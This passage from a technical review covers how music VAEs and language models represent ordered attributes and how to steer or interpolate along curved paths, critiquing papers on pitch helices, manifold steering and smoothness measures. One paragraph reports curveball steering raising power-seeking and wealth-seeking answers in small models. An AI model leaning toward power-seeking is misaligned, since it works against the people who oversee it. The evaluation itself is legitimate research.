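They then merged keys to find out which ones the probe confused. Merging relative keys left 9 classes and raised the accuracy to 83.4%. Merging parallel keys left 12 classes and gave 65.3%, no better than before. The comparison slightly favors relative keys, because chance accuracy is 11.1% with 9 classes and 8.3% with 12, and because merging relative keys joined nine pairs rather than six. But these differences are small next to the 18-point gap, and most of the original probe's errors were between relative keys. Like Sadek and Bakarji's autoencoder, Aria seems to place keys with the same notes close together.

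To steer from one key to another, Silberschein and colleagues subtracted one key's probe weights from the other's, scaled the result to the average length of the activations, and added it at layers 11 to 15. They tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the largest effect:

| Steering | Strength α | Main effect on the final chord |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the parallel minor | 0.10 | 57% ended on the parallel minor's tonic |
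| Toward the relative minor | 0.15 | 32% ended on the relative minor's tonic |
| Toward minor in general | 0.25 | Endings on the usual tonic fell from 110 to 58, with no particular chord replacing it |

Silberschein and colleagues explain the difference between relative and parallel keys by their geometry. They argue that relative keys are close together and hard for the model to tell apart, so a push from one toward the other is ambiguous, while parallel keys are separated well enough for a small push to have a clear effect. This would explain the results, but it isn't obvious that nearness should make steering harder, since a nearby target requires a shorter move.

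The test also favored the parallel minor, because each excerpt stopped on the dominant of its original key. For an excerpt in C major, that chord is G major, which leads as naturally to C minor as to C major. The dominant of A minor, the relative minor, is E major. Aria could therefore end in the parallel minor by changing one note of the expected chord, but ending in the relative minor meant departing from the usual resolution. Stopping the music on a chord equally suited to both minor keys would distinguish between the two explanations.

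The result for mode matters more for steering in general. The mode probe was accurate, and moving along its direction changed the output, but not toward any particular key. A likely reason is that "minor" alone doesn't specify a key. From C major, it could mean A minor, C minor or any of the ten other minor keys. If the major keys form one ring and the minor keys another, the average of each group is the center of its ring, and the vector between the centers contains no information about which minor key to move to. A difference in means over many keys would have the same problem.

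### The pitch helix

Pitch has both a linear and a circular part. Notes go from low to high, but a C also resembles every other C more than it resembles the B next to it. The psychologist Roger Shepard modeled this with a helix, in which height represents how high a note is and the angle represents its name. In the simplest version, the note p semitones above a starting C is at

(cos 30°p, sin 30°p, hp)

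where h is the rise per semitone. Twelve semitones make a full turn, so each note sits directly above the one an octave lower.

If a model stores pitch this way, adding the vector from one C to the next raises every note by an octave. Adding half of that vector to a C doesn't produce F♯, the note half an octave up, because the result has the height of F♯ but the angle of C, and F♯ is on the opposite side of the helix. Prokopiou and colleagues' pitch vector could still work well on a helix, because they measured the average pitch of whole passages, which depends more on height than on the names of the notes.

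Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, looked for the helix in MusicGen and in Jukebox, another model that generates audio. They ran 36 notes, covering three octaves, through each model on each of 92 synthesized instruments, and averaged the activations over time to get one vector per note. For every layer, they found the five directions in which these vectors varied most and projected the vectors onto each of the ten possible sets of three directions. They fitted a helix to each projection and scored it by the inverse of the mean squared distance between the points and the helix. An instrument's score was its best across all projections and layers.

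The average score was 2.28 for Jukebox and 1.16 for MusicGen, compared with 0.371 for random points in three dimensions. Every instrument scored above 0.371 in Jukebox, and the results for MusicGen were similar, so Yagi and colleagues concluded that both models represent pitch as a helix.

This comparison favors the models too much. Jukebox has 72 layers, so each of its scores is the best of 720 fits, whereas the random score is an average over sets of points with no choice of picture or layer. Activations also probably change gradually as pitch rises, while random points jump from one note to the next. Any smooth curve should fit a helix better than scattered points do, even if it has nothing to do with octaves. The search only allowed helices that complete a turn in 4 to 12 semitones, so it could not have detected a twist slower than one turn per octave.

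Results with artificial sounds confirm that 0.371 is too low a baseline. Yagi and colleagues synthesized notes from chosen sets of frequencies and ran them through the same search in Jukebox. Pure tones, which contain a single frequency, scored 0.619, and the lowest of all 137 types of sound scored 0.583. Yagi and colleagues say pure tones don't form a helix, although they pass the same test as the instruments. A baseline of about 0.6 is fairer for Jukebox, and Jukebox's average of 2.28 is still well above that.

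The differences between sounds are better evidence, since every sound had the same advantage from the search. Among the artificial sounds, notes made only of frequencies an octave or more apart scored highest, at 7.74. Among the instruments, a Hammond organ scored highest, at 9.41, and an ocarina, whose sound is close to a pure tone, scored lowest, at 0.81. But a note made of octaves shares most of its frequencies with the same note an octave higher, so some of the circular structure may already be in the sound. Yagi and colleagues leave open whether the structure arises in the transformer or earlier in the system. The shape also varied, with an electric guitar producing a helix with two turns per octave, so a vector for raising pitch on one instrument might fail on another.

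### An order imposed on categories

A researcher can also build an order into a model's training. Pati and Lerch (2021), in *Is Disentanglement Enough?*, trained VAEs on short melodies so that particular latent dimensions would control particular attributes. Two of their three methods required each attribute to be a number. The melodies used major, harmonic minor and blues scales, so Pati and Lerch coded the scales by their place in the list, as 0, ½ and 1.

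This implies that harmonic minor is halfway between major and blues. A simple way to check is to count the notes that belong to only one scale of each pair, using the common six-note blues scale and starting every scale on C:

- Major and harmonic minor differ by 4 notes (E, A, E♭, A♭).
- Harmonic minor and blues differ by 5 (D, A♭, B, G♭, B♭).
- Major and blues differ by 7 (D, E, A, B, E♭, G♭, B♭).

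If the scales were on a line, the two smaller distances would add up to the largest. Here they add up to 9, so the scales form a triangle by this measure.

The scale was hard to control, and with one of the numerical methods it did not change at all along its own dimension. The order these methods impose on the scales can't be the only cause, because the third method treated the scales as unordered classes and still produced some melodies that fit none of them. With the third method, moving in the same direction along a dimension could also turn a rising arpeggio into a falling one for one chord and do the reverse for another, because training did not fix the direction of the values.

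Ordering an attribute's values by measurement is safer than taking the order from a list. Eerola and Schutz, for instance, treat mode as a continuum by comparing how well the best-fitting major key and the best-fitting minor key match a passage. Their measure gives intermediate values to music that is partly major and partly minor. A researcher could average the activations at those values and check whether they lie between the averages for major and minor.

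### A procedure for checking the shape

Even when an attribute's values have a genuine order, they may not lie on a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line of text. Counts are clearly ordered, but the average activations for 150 different counts lie on a twisting curve that occupies six dimensions. Viewed in three of those dimensions, the curve looks much like a helix.

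Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, also found curves for ages and letters, and rings for weekdays and months, in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. They then compared distances between these averages with distances between the model's output probabilities. For ages, straight-line distances between activations correlated at only 0.36 with distances between outputs, while distances along a fitted curve correlated at 0.999. For letters, the figures were 0.71 and 0.999.

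The near-perfect correlations are limited evidence, because Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distances between outputs along a curve too. If two curves pass through the same values in the same order at fairly even steps, distances along them will agree almost automatically. The 0.36 for straight distances is more informative, because if the ages had been evenly spaced on a line, straight distances would have matched the output distances about as well as the curved ones did.

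A version of their method can serve as a check before steering:

1. Choose at least five values of the attribute and collect many examples of each, keeping other properties as similar as possible. Average the vectors for each value. Three averages can reveal a bend but not much about its shape.

2. Estimate the noise. Split the examples of each value into halves and average them separately. The two averages should be much closer to each other than to those of neighboring values. Otherwise, random errors will make a straight line look crooked.

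3. Plot the averages along the directions in which they vary most, and look at more than the first two directions. A helix seen from the end looks like a circle, and from the side it can look like a wavy line.

4. Fit a smooth curve through the averages. Wurgaft and colleagues used cubic splines, which join the points with smooth pieces, after reducing the activations to 64 dimensions. As *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) points out, this requires labels for the examples and a decision in advance about the order of the values and whether they form a ring. If the order is in doubt, try several and compare the lengths of the curves. On the ring of keys above, straight segments that visit the keys by semitones have a total length of 23.2, compared with 6.2 by fifths.

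5. For each pair of values, divide the straight distance by the distance along the curve. On a line, the ratio is 1. For C and F♯, on opposite sides of the ring, it is 2 / 3.11, or 0.64. If the values seem to form an open sequence but the first and last are close together, the curve is probably a ring.

When the ratios are all close to 1, a single vector with an adjustable strength is reasonable. When ratios are low, the steering path needs to bend with the curve. If no order gives a smooth curve, as may happen with a set of scales, the best option is a separate vector for each pair of values, but applying one at half strength shouldn't be expected to produce anything in between.

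## Choosing the path between two points

The straight line αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂ is the simplest path between two vectors. But the points between them may be unlike the model's usual codes or activations, even when the model produced both endpoints. The alternatives are an arc that preserves the vectors' length or a curve that fits those usual codes or activations.

### Arcs between latent codes

In music models, the middle of a straight line between two codes comes too close to the origin. A code drawn from MusicVAE's prior has 512 entries, and the square of each entry averages 1, so the code's squared length is about 512. Its length is therefore about 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The prior's density is highest at the origin, but there is so little volume near it that almost every draw lands in a thin shell, roughly 21 to 24 away.

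Averaging two independent codes partly cancels their entries. Each entry of the midpoint has a variance of ½, so the squared length is about 256 and the length about 16, roughly nine standard deviations below the typical length. Even a tenth of the way along the line, the length is 20.5, three standard deviations below. A decoder trained on draws from the shell has processed almost no codes this short.

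Spherical interpolation follows an arc instead:

s(α) = [sin(αθ) / sin θ] z₁ + [sin((1 − α)θ) / sin θ] z₂

Here θ is the angle between the two codes. In 512 dimensions, the angle between two independent draws is almost always within a few degrees of 90°. At θ = 90°, the midpoint is 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂ instead of the straight line's 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, so its length stays at 22.6. White recommended this formula for image models in 2016, and Roberts and colleagues used it for MusicVAE.

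The arc matters less if the codes are only 20° apart, as two variations of one tune might be, because the straight midpoint is then just 1.5% too short. It also matters less with two latent dimensions instead of 512, because lengths then vary so much that the midpoint's length isn't unusual. The figure of 22.6 strictly applies only to codes drawn from the prior. Roberts and colleagues loosened the KL term, so the codes of actual melodies may have other lengths.

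*Flat Latent Manifolds for Human-machine Co-creation of Music* (2022) objects to arcs because they keep the output close to the training data, while a musician may want combinations that the data doesn't contain, and because they make the change along the path less smooth. The paper doesn't test the second claim, since its comparison with MusicVAE used straight lines. The claim has some basis, because a quarter circle is 11% longer than the line joining its ends, so the same number of points leaves slightly larger gaps, but this difference seems too small to decide between arcs and lines.

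### Angular steering

Language models have no prior to fix the length of an activation, but angles still matter because most layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so they respond mainly to its direction. As the strength α of a steering vector v grows, each further increase changes that direction less. If αv is at right angles to the activation and equally long, adding it turns the activation by 45°. Making αv three times as long turns the activation by 72°, ten times as long turns it by 84°, and no strength turns it past 90°.

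Angular steering, which Vu and Nguyen introduced in 2025, works in angular coordinates, according to *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. Within a chosen plane, the activation has a length r and an angle φ, and a rotation by δ changes only the angle:

(r cos φ, r sin φ) → (r cos(φ + δ), r sin(φ + δ))

Rotating a representation by a chosen angle is similar to spherical interpolation, except that the angle replaces the second endpoint. Rotation preserves the vector's length, but someone still has to choose the plane, and the arc is always centered on the origin. If a model arranges the days of the week on a circle centered elsewhere, the rotation won't follow that circle.

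### Measuring distance in the output

An arc corrects only the length. A more general method compares paths by how much the output changes along them. Let f be the decoder and J(z) its Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives the rate at which each output changes with each latent coordinate. A small step d changes the output by about Jd, and the squared size of that change is

‖Jd‖² = dᵀJᵀJd = dᵀGd, with G = JᵀJ

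G is the pullback metric, so called because it carries distances in the output back into the latent space. Adding up the small steps gives the length of a whole path z(t):

L = ∫ √(żᵀ G(z) ż) dt

where ż is the rate at which the path moves. The geodesic is the path that makes L smallest.

Suppose a latent space has two coordinates, a step along the first changes the output three times as much as an equal step along the second, and the two changes are independent. Then G has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If G is the same everywhere, the geodesics are still straight lines, because they bend only where G varies. If the output changes ten times as fast in some patch between two codes as it does elsewhere, the shortest path may go around the patch.

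However, a short path isn't always a good one. If the decoder returns the same nonsense for every code in a hole, G is near zero there, so crossing the hole adds almost no length to the path. Some versions of the metric add a term for the decoder's uncertainty, which makes paths through such regions longer.

### Training the space so that straight lines work

Researchers first searched for geodesics in models that had already finished training. The Flat-Manifold Music-VAE, the subject of *Flat Latent Manifolds for Human-machine Co-creation of Music*, removes the need for a search. It keeps MusicVAE's two-part decoder and adds this penalty during training:

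η ‖G(z) − c²I‖²

I is the identity matrix, c² is the average of G's diagonal entries over the current batch, and η sets the penalty's weight. The penalty pushes G toward the same value everywhere and in every direction. If the penalty reached zero, every geodesic would be a straight line, and distances between codes would be proportional to distances between outputs.

Training applies this penalty at points (1 − α)zᵢ + αzⱼ, where zᵢ and zⱼ are the codes of two training pieces and α is random, sometimes slightly below 0 or above 1. The penalty therefore constrains the outputs between codes, which an ordinary VAE's objective doesn't do directly. It controls only how fast the output changes there, not what the output is, because there is no real piece to compare it with. The model estimates J from small changes to the code, since exact derivatives take a lot of computation, and it learns its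 prior, because a standard normal prior can pull together pieces that are very different.

One test withheld the pieces in the middle of the range for a property such as note density or pitch, trained the model on the rest, and measured how well it reconstructed the withheld pieces. When the middle half of the cello excerpts by note density was withheld, the Flat-Manifold model got 14.5% of the time steps wrong, compared with 61.6% for MusicVAE. For piano excerpts withheld by pitch, the error rates were 16.5% and 43.1%. Both models had 64 latent dimensions, far fewer than the 512 that Roberts and colleagues used, so MusicVAE may have been at a disadvantage. The test shows only that intermediate pieces have usable codes, not that a straight line between two other pieces passes through those codes.

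Flatness does not change the shape of an attribute. If the twelve major keys form a ring in a flat latent space, the straight line from C major to F♯ major still crosses the middle of the ring, no matter how evenly the output changes along the way.

A different kind of straightness is useful for recorded audio. Torres, Moussallam and Meseguer-Brocal (2025), in *Learning Linearity in Audio Consistency Autoencoders via Implicit Regularization*, trained an autoencoder so that arithmetic on codes matches arithmetic on sound. They changed neither the architecture nor the objective, only the training examples:

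- Scaling: they multiplied a recording's code by a random number and required the decoder to produce the recording at that volume. The decoder never received the number itself.
- Adding: they mixed two recordings, replaced the mixture's code with the average of the two separate codes, and required the decoder to produce the mixture.

To test addition, they split songs into vocals, bass, drums and everything else, added the four codes, and decoded the sum. They then measured the distance between the spectrum of the result and that of the full mix after encoding and decoding. The distance was 0.99, compared with 5.21 for the same architecture trained on the same data without these changes. Reconstruction was about as accurate as without them. The encoder was still far from exactly linear, since the sum of the four codes differed from the full mix's code by 60% of that code's length, down from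 273%. Training without the scaling examples raised the distance to 4.24, while training without the adding examples raised it to 1.68. Scaling probably mattered more because a sum of four codes can be much larger than any average the decoder trained on.

At the midpoint in this model, both recordings play together at half volume. If one is a slow drumbeat and the other a fast one, a listener hears both rather than a single drumbeat at a medium tempo. An audio engineer wants this result, but Roberts and colleagues meant something else by interpolation.

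These researchers could all train the space to suit the path. People who steer language models usually work with a finished model. Retraining it to straighten its representation of the weekdays would be expensive and might change much else, so they have to find a path through the activations the model already has.

The contrast isn't absolute. In *Re-Bottleneck*, Bralios, Casebeer and Smaragdis (2025) kept an audio autoencoder frozen and trained a small second autoencoder on its codes, with extra loss terms to give the inner codes a chosen structure. In one version, the earliest channels carry the most important information. Training the second autoencoder took under 48 GPU hours, compared with about 14,500 for the original model. They didn't try to straighten paths, but a small network on top of a frozen model can evidently provide better coordinates, and some newer steering methods use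 the same idea.

### The circle of weekdays

The circle of weekdays, which Engels and colleagues reported in 2024, shows why the path matters in a language model. Suppose that it has a radius of 1, with Monday at 0° and the other days following at intervals of 51.4°. Thursday is then at 154.3°. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday lies at a distance of

cos(154.3° / 2) = 0.22

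from the center. Tuesday and Wednesday, which ought to be the closest days, are 0.81 away from this point, and Saturday, on the far side of the circle, is 1.22 away. On the arc, the midpoint is 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 from Saturday. Short moves cause much less trouble. Between Monday and Tuesday, the straight midpoint still has a radius of 0.90.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They used the average activations for each answer at layer 28, near the end of the network. For the straight path, they moved from one average to another. For the curved path, which they call manifold steering, they moved along the spline through all the averages. If s(u) is the point at position u on the spline, the path is

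s(αu₁ + (1 − α)u₂)

so α still runs evenly from 0 to 1, but it interpolates the position on the curve. At each of 50 points along a path, they replaced the activation at the end of the prompt, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. They averaged the results over 16 prompts.

The probability passed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't adjacent along the straight line. Near the middle, words unrelated to weekdays sometimes received more probability than any single day.

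The flat circle alone doesn't explain the jumps. If the later layers scored each day by how far the activation pointed toward it, Tuesday and Wednesday would still score highest at the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday, though by a small margin. The model would answer with low confidence but wouldn't skip a day. The jumps suggest that each day also has its own direction outside the plane of the circle. The straight line mixes Monday's and Thursday's directions but includes none of Tuesday's. This is plausible at such a late layer, where the activation has to specify a particular word.

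### How natural the outputs are

To put a number on the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, this time through the model's average output probabilities when they didn't intervene. They then measured how far each steered output p was from the nearest point q on that curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

d = −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the steered model gives Monday and Thursday a probability of 0.5 each, and the nearest normal output gives Monday a probability of 1, the distance is −ln √0.5, or 0.35. A path's energy is the sum of the distances at its 50 points, and a lower energy means more natural outputs.

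| Task | Energy, straight path | Energy, curved path | Fit of the optimized path to the curve (R²) | Fit of the straight line to the curve (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved paths have 2.8 times lower energy on average. Dividing the energy by the number of points gives a better idea of the size of the effect. For weekdays, the average distance is 0.019 on the straight path and 0.007 on the curved one, so even the straight path mostly stays close to normal outputs. For ages, the difference is substantial, with averages of 0.27 and 0.10.

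The two right-hand columns come from a test in the opposite direction. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the curve of normal outputs, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and used an optimizer to search for activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line and used no information about the curve of activations. The optimized paths bent toward that curve in all four tasks, but followed it much less closely for ages.

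This is good evidence that the curvature matters in the model and isn't just a product of fitting splines, but it doesn't show that the curve is the only path to those outputs. For months, letters and ages, the researchers penalized activations whose lengths differed from those at the ends of the path, to keep the optimizer out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". Apparently, unusually long activations can also produce the right answers.

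The energy comparison has a more serious weakness, because the two methods differed in more than their paths. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced all 4,096 entries of the activation on the straight path, but on the curved path they replaced only the 64 directions in which the activations varied most and left the rest as the prompt had produced it. Some of the gain may therefore come from disturbing the activation less.

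*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* provides something like the missing control. It repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the same model and confined both methods to 64 directions. On its own energy scale, the straight path scored 0.1014 for weekdays and the spline 0.1011. The spline was slightly better for letters and slightly worse for months and ages. But the steering did not work properly. At the end of a weekday path, the intended day had only a 5% probability with either method. Paths that barely affect the output will score alike, so the similar scores don't show that the curve is unhelpful, and how much it contributes remains open.

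Wurgaft and colleagues also extended the method to surfaces. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid, and the model learned which words were neighbors from long random walks over the grid. Steering along a surface fitted to the activations moved the model's predictions smoothly across the grid, while steering along straight lines again produced jumps.

Another experiment used a small video model of a car in a valley. It resembles the music case more closely because one can look at what the model decodes. Halfway along the straight path, the car was blurred or ambiguously placed, and then it jumped to its destination. Along the curve, it drove up the hill. These pictures are more convincing than the correlation of 0.99 between distances in activations and in outputs. Those outputs were probabilities computed from the activations' distances to points on the curve, so the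 two sets of distances were bound to agree.

### Finding a path without labels or an order

Manifold steering needs labels, an order, and answers that are values on a single scale or grid. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order. For weekdays and months, they read the order from the angles of the averages, but they chose a closed curve beforehand. Each answer was one word long and was a point on the scale. Nobody has a list of the values of sycophancy, and a sycophantic answer may take several paragraphs. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also suggest that linear steering is generally unreliable because it assumes a flat space, but their four tasks about counting are thin support for that claim.

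*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* tries to do without the labels and the order. It needs only a list of the possible answers, such as the names of the seven days. It trains a small network to encode activations so that the distance between two codes matches the distance between the language model's corresponding outputs. The network's derivatives give G = JᵀJ, as a decoder's do in a music model, and an optimizer looks for the shortest path under G.

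The learned paths were more natural than the straight line and the spline when there were few possible answers, and less natural when there were many. Their energy, which is lower for more natural paths, was 0.009 for weekdays, compared with 0.101 for the better of the two alternatives, and 0.046 for months, compared with 0.112. It was 0.035 for letters, compared with 0.023, and 0.53 for ages, compared with 0.19. For ages, the learned path also passed through only 14% of the intermediate values, while the spline, which has the order built in, passed through 95%.

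The learned path did make the intended answer more likely. For months of the year, the probability of that answer at the end of the path was 47%, compared with 13% for both alternatives. The path's shape can't explain this difference, since all the paths lead to the same average. The difference arose because the new method replaced the whole activation, while the others replaced only 64 directions of it. This may also explain some of the difference along the way. Testing a straight path through the full activation would show whether it does, but the paper leaves that comparison to future work.

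For weekdays, the paper also calculated the exact metric by differentiating through the language model's last layers. These paths took about six times as much computing time and differed from the learned ones by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. That suggests the small network is a good substitute, at least with seven possible answers. But the two sets of paths would also agree this closely if neither had moved far from the straight line, which is another reason to want the missing comparison.

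Curveball steering needs even less information, only the usual two groups of examples. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel PCA to describe activations with new coordinates that include products of the original entries. The method computes the difference between the two groups' means in those coordinates, adds a multiple of it to the current activation, and converts the result back approximately. It restores the part of the activation that the new coordinates can't express, unchanged. A straight step in the new coordinates is curved in the original space, and its direction and size there depend on the starting activation.

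The tests covered two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. In Llama, curved steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering, and it also did better for wealth-seeking and self-awareness. Straight steering did better for corrigibility, humor, excitement and rudeness, the last by 86 points to 26 on a judge's 100-point scale. In Phi, curved steering raised corrigible answers by 93 points and straight steering by only 2. Straight steering changed none of the four multiple-choice behaviors in Phi by more than 3 points, so it may not have had a suitable layer and range of strengths. The abstract's claim that the curved method "consistently outperforms" the linear one is too strong for these results.

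Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature, but their measurement of it is hard to interpret. They trained VAEs on the activations, computed the geodesic distance between pairs of latent codes, and divided it by the straight distance between them. They take a ratio other than 1 as evidence that the activation space is not flat. But the geodesic distance is in the units of the activations and the straight distance is in the units of the latent code, so a decoder that multiplied every code by five would give a ratio of 5 even in a flat space.

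Their experiment with artificial data is clearer. They placed two groups of points on a sphere and varied its size. On large spheres, which are nearly flat, straight and curved steering performed about equally. On small ones, straight steering left the surface, while curved steering stayed much closer to it. This agrees with the weekday example, where the benefit of a curved path also depends on the length of the move relative to the radius of the curve.

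### What should lie halfway

The choice of path depends on what the midpoint should mean. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a case where the possible meanings are easy to tell apart. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly matched the distribution. The activations for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, lay along a curve.

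The researchers then steered the model from a mean of 300 toward one of 500 by adding half the difference between the averages for 700 and 300. The predictions shifted to around 500 but spread out much more than before. When they instead followed a spline through the averages, the spread stayed closer to 100. They show this in plots and give no score for the difference.

A wide spread isn't a meaningless answer, though. Suppose someone thinks that the mean is either 300 or 700, with equal probability. Their prediction for the next number has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of

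√(100² + 200²) = 224

This corresponds to two recordings playing at once, whereas a mean of 500 with a standard deviation of 100 corresponds to a melody in between. Even without steering, the model sometimes takes the route with the wider spread. When the numbers in the list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean moved quickly, but the predicted spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

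So a straight path can lead to outputs that resemble ordinary uncertainty, and these will look unnatural when measured against a curve fitted only through confident answers. Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar structure in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked it to count further ahead from a given weekday, it became less sure of the answer, and the activations formed a series of circles, one for each range of difficulty. Moving around one of these circles changed the day but kept uncertainty about the same. One should therefore follow a circle to steer from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday, but not to make the model hesitate between Monday and Thursday. A straight line might come closer to producing that hesitation.

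## Testing whether the change along the path is gradual

A path can be of little use for blending even if every point on it decodes to something sensible. If the output stays the same for half the path and then turns into something else within one small step, there is no intermediate blend to choose. Smoothness should therefore be tested separately, as Roberts and colleagues did for MusicVAE.

### MusicVAE's interpolation experiment

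The researchers took 1,024 pairs of 16-bar melodies from their evaluation set. For each pair, A and B, they decoded points between the two codes, with α running from 0 at A to 1 at B. They then averaged two measurements over all the pairs.

One was the Hamming distance from A, the share of the 256 time steps at which the decoded melody differs from A. The other was the melody's cost under a 5-gram model, a simple statistical model that predicts each token from the four before it. A high cost means that the melody contains sequences of notes that are rare in real melodies. Some melodies cost more than others to begin with, so they divided by a weighted average of the costs at the two ends:

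C(α) / [αC(B) + (1 − α)C(A)]

A ratio of 1 means that the decoded melody is as plausible as the originals.

As a baseline, Roberts and colleagues also mixed the notes directly, taking B's token with probability α at each time step and A's token otherwise. The baseline's Hamming distance grows linearly by construction, but its cost rises sharply in the middle of the path because notes from two unrelated melodies clash in harmony and rhythm. MusicVAE with an ordinary decoder did better, and with the conductor its cost ratio stayed at about 1 along the whole path. The Hamming distance rose steadily for every method. Roberts and colleagues concluded that the output changes gradually, rather than staying on one melody for several steps and then jumping to the other.

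This doesn't follow from an average. Suppose that A and B differ at 100 time steps and that a path between them has 20 steps. On a gradual path, each step changes 5 tokens. On an abrupt path, 19 steps change nothing and one step changes all 100. If the jump is equally likely to come at any step, the average over many abrupt paths is identical to the gradual one:

| Path | Distance from A after 5 steps | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 | Largest single step |
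|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 5 |
| Jumps at step 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Jumps at step 13 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of 20 abrupt paths, one for each possible jump | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 100 |

The cost ratio has the same weakness. On an abrupt path, the output at α is B with probability α and A otherwise, so its expected cost is αC(B) + (1 − α)C(A), and the expected ratio is 1. A decoder that could only reproduce one of the two originals would therefore have passed both tests.

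MusicVAE can blend two melodies, though the example that opens the paper covers only one pair. The midpoint between melodies A and B has a repeating pattern like A's, a higher register and intermittent pauses like B's, and a key that belongs to neither. Plotting the median distance instead of the average would have been more informative. If every path jumps at a random point, the median stays at 0 until halfway and then leaps to the full distance, because by then half of the paths have jumped. If every path is gradual, the median rises as steadily as the average.

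### The largest step between neighbors

*Flat Latent Manifolds for Human-machine Co-creation of Music* uses a measure that avoids the problem. If x₀, x₁, …, x_N are the decoded pieces along a path and D is the Hamming distance, the measure is

max D(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

over all neighboring pairs. It finds the largest step on each path before any averaging, so jumps at different places can't cancel out. In the table above, it gives 5 for the gradual path and 100 for every abrupt one.

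The paper reports this measure for 1,000 pairs of pieces, with 20 interpolated points per pair. MusicVAE's largest steps shrank when it had more latent dimensions, but the Flat-Manifold model's largest steps were smaller overall, with far fewer dimensions. The abrupt changes in MusicVAE's interpolations are also audible, according to the paper. However, the MusicVAE interpolations followed straight lines, whose midpoints are too close to the origin, so some of the jumps may come from the path and not from the decoder.

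A decoder that turned every code into the same melody would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so it is better to divide the largest step by the distance between the two decoded ends. Random sampling can also create differences that look like a jump. Roberts and colleagues drew their tokens at random from the decoder's probabilities, so the same code can decode to two different melodies. Their note-mixing baseline is an extreme case. If each point on the path is a fresh random mix, two neighbors near the middle differ at about 50 of the 100 time steps, even though the average distance from A increases linearly along the path. Always taking the most likely token removes this noise, as does reusing the same random numbers at every point.

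Dividing the path into more steps helps distinguish a jump from a fairly steep slope. With 40 steps instead of 20, the largest change in a single step falls from 5 to about 2 or 3 on the gradual path but stays at 100 on the abrupt one.

The same paper tested attribute vectors by adding each one at random strengths from −1 to 1 and correlating the strength with the resulting attribute. For note density in two-bar piano excerpts, the correlation was 0.89 in the Flat-Manifold model and 0.48 in a 512-dimensional MusicVAE. The Flat-Manifold model's vector therefore controls density more reliably, but a high correlation is weak evidence that the change is gradual. An attribute that jumps from a low value to a high one at strength zero, and is otherwise constant, would still have a correlation of 0.87 with the strength.

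### Single examples and listeners

More recent music papers often give less evidence that the change is gradual. In *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM*, Ou and Wang (2025) trained a VAE that encodes one bar of one instrument's part as 64 numbers, for use in a system that generates whole songs. To check for smoothness, they picked two codes at random and decoded eight points along the line between them, including the ends. They describe the result as clearly smooth, with gradual changes in pitch, timing, duration and instrument.

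That is only one path, and even if half of all the paths in this latent space had a jump, a randomly chosen path would have an even chance of showing none. The instrument can't change gradually, because a single token specifies it and that token has to switch at some point along the path. Ou and Wang argue that smoothness matters for their generator because it makes small errors in a code less harmful, so it would have been worth computing the largest step on a thousand pairs.

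Hamming distance is also a crude measure of how different two melodies sound. Starting a melody a sixteenth note later changes most of its tokens but hardly changes the tune, while one wrong note changes a single token and may ruin it. In *PianoTree VAE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had people judge the interpolations instead. They compared their model, which encodes eight beats of piano music, with four other VAEs, one of them similar to the two-bar version of MusicVAE. In a double-blind survey, 33 people each listened to three pairs of excerpts with five interpolations per pair, all along arcs. For each pair, they chose the most musical interpolation and the one with the smoothest transition. PianoTree VAE did best on both.

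Asking listeners to pick the smoothest of five interpolations only ranks the models, because a listener who heard a jump in all five still had to pick one. Roberts and colleagues also ran listening tests, but they compared random samples from their models with real music and included no interpolations. None of these tests measures how often an ordinary listener would hear a jump on a path through a music VAE.

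### Stable regions in language models

The evidence for jumps is much more direct in language models, because researchers measured individual paths. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, found that small changes to an early activation in GPT-2 hardly affected the later layers, but beyond a certain point the output changed abruptly. They called the regions where changes had little effect activation plateaus.

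Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied this in two families of models, OLMo and Qwen2, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the activations A and B after the first layer, at the last token. Then they ran it on the first prompt again, replaced A with a point on the straight line from A to B, and let the remaining layers run. If F is the resulting activation after the last layer, the change in output is

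d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

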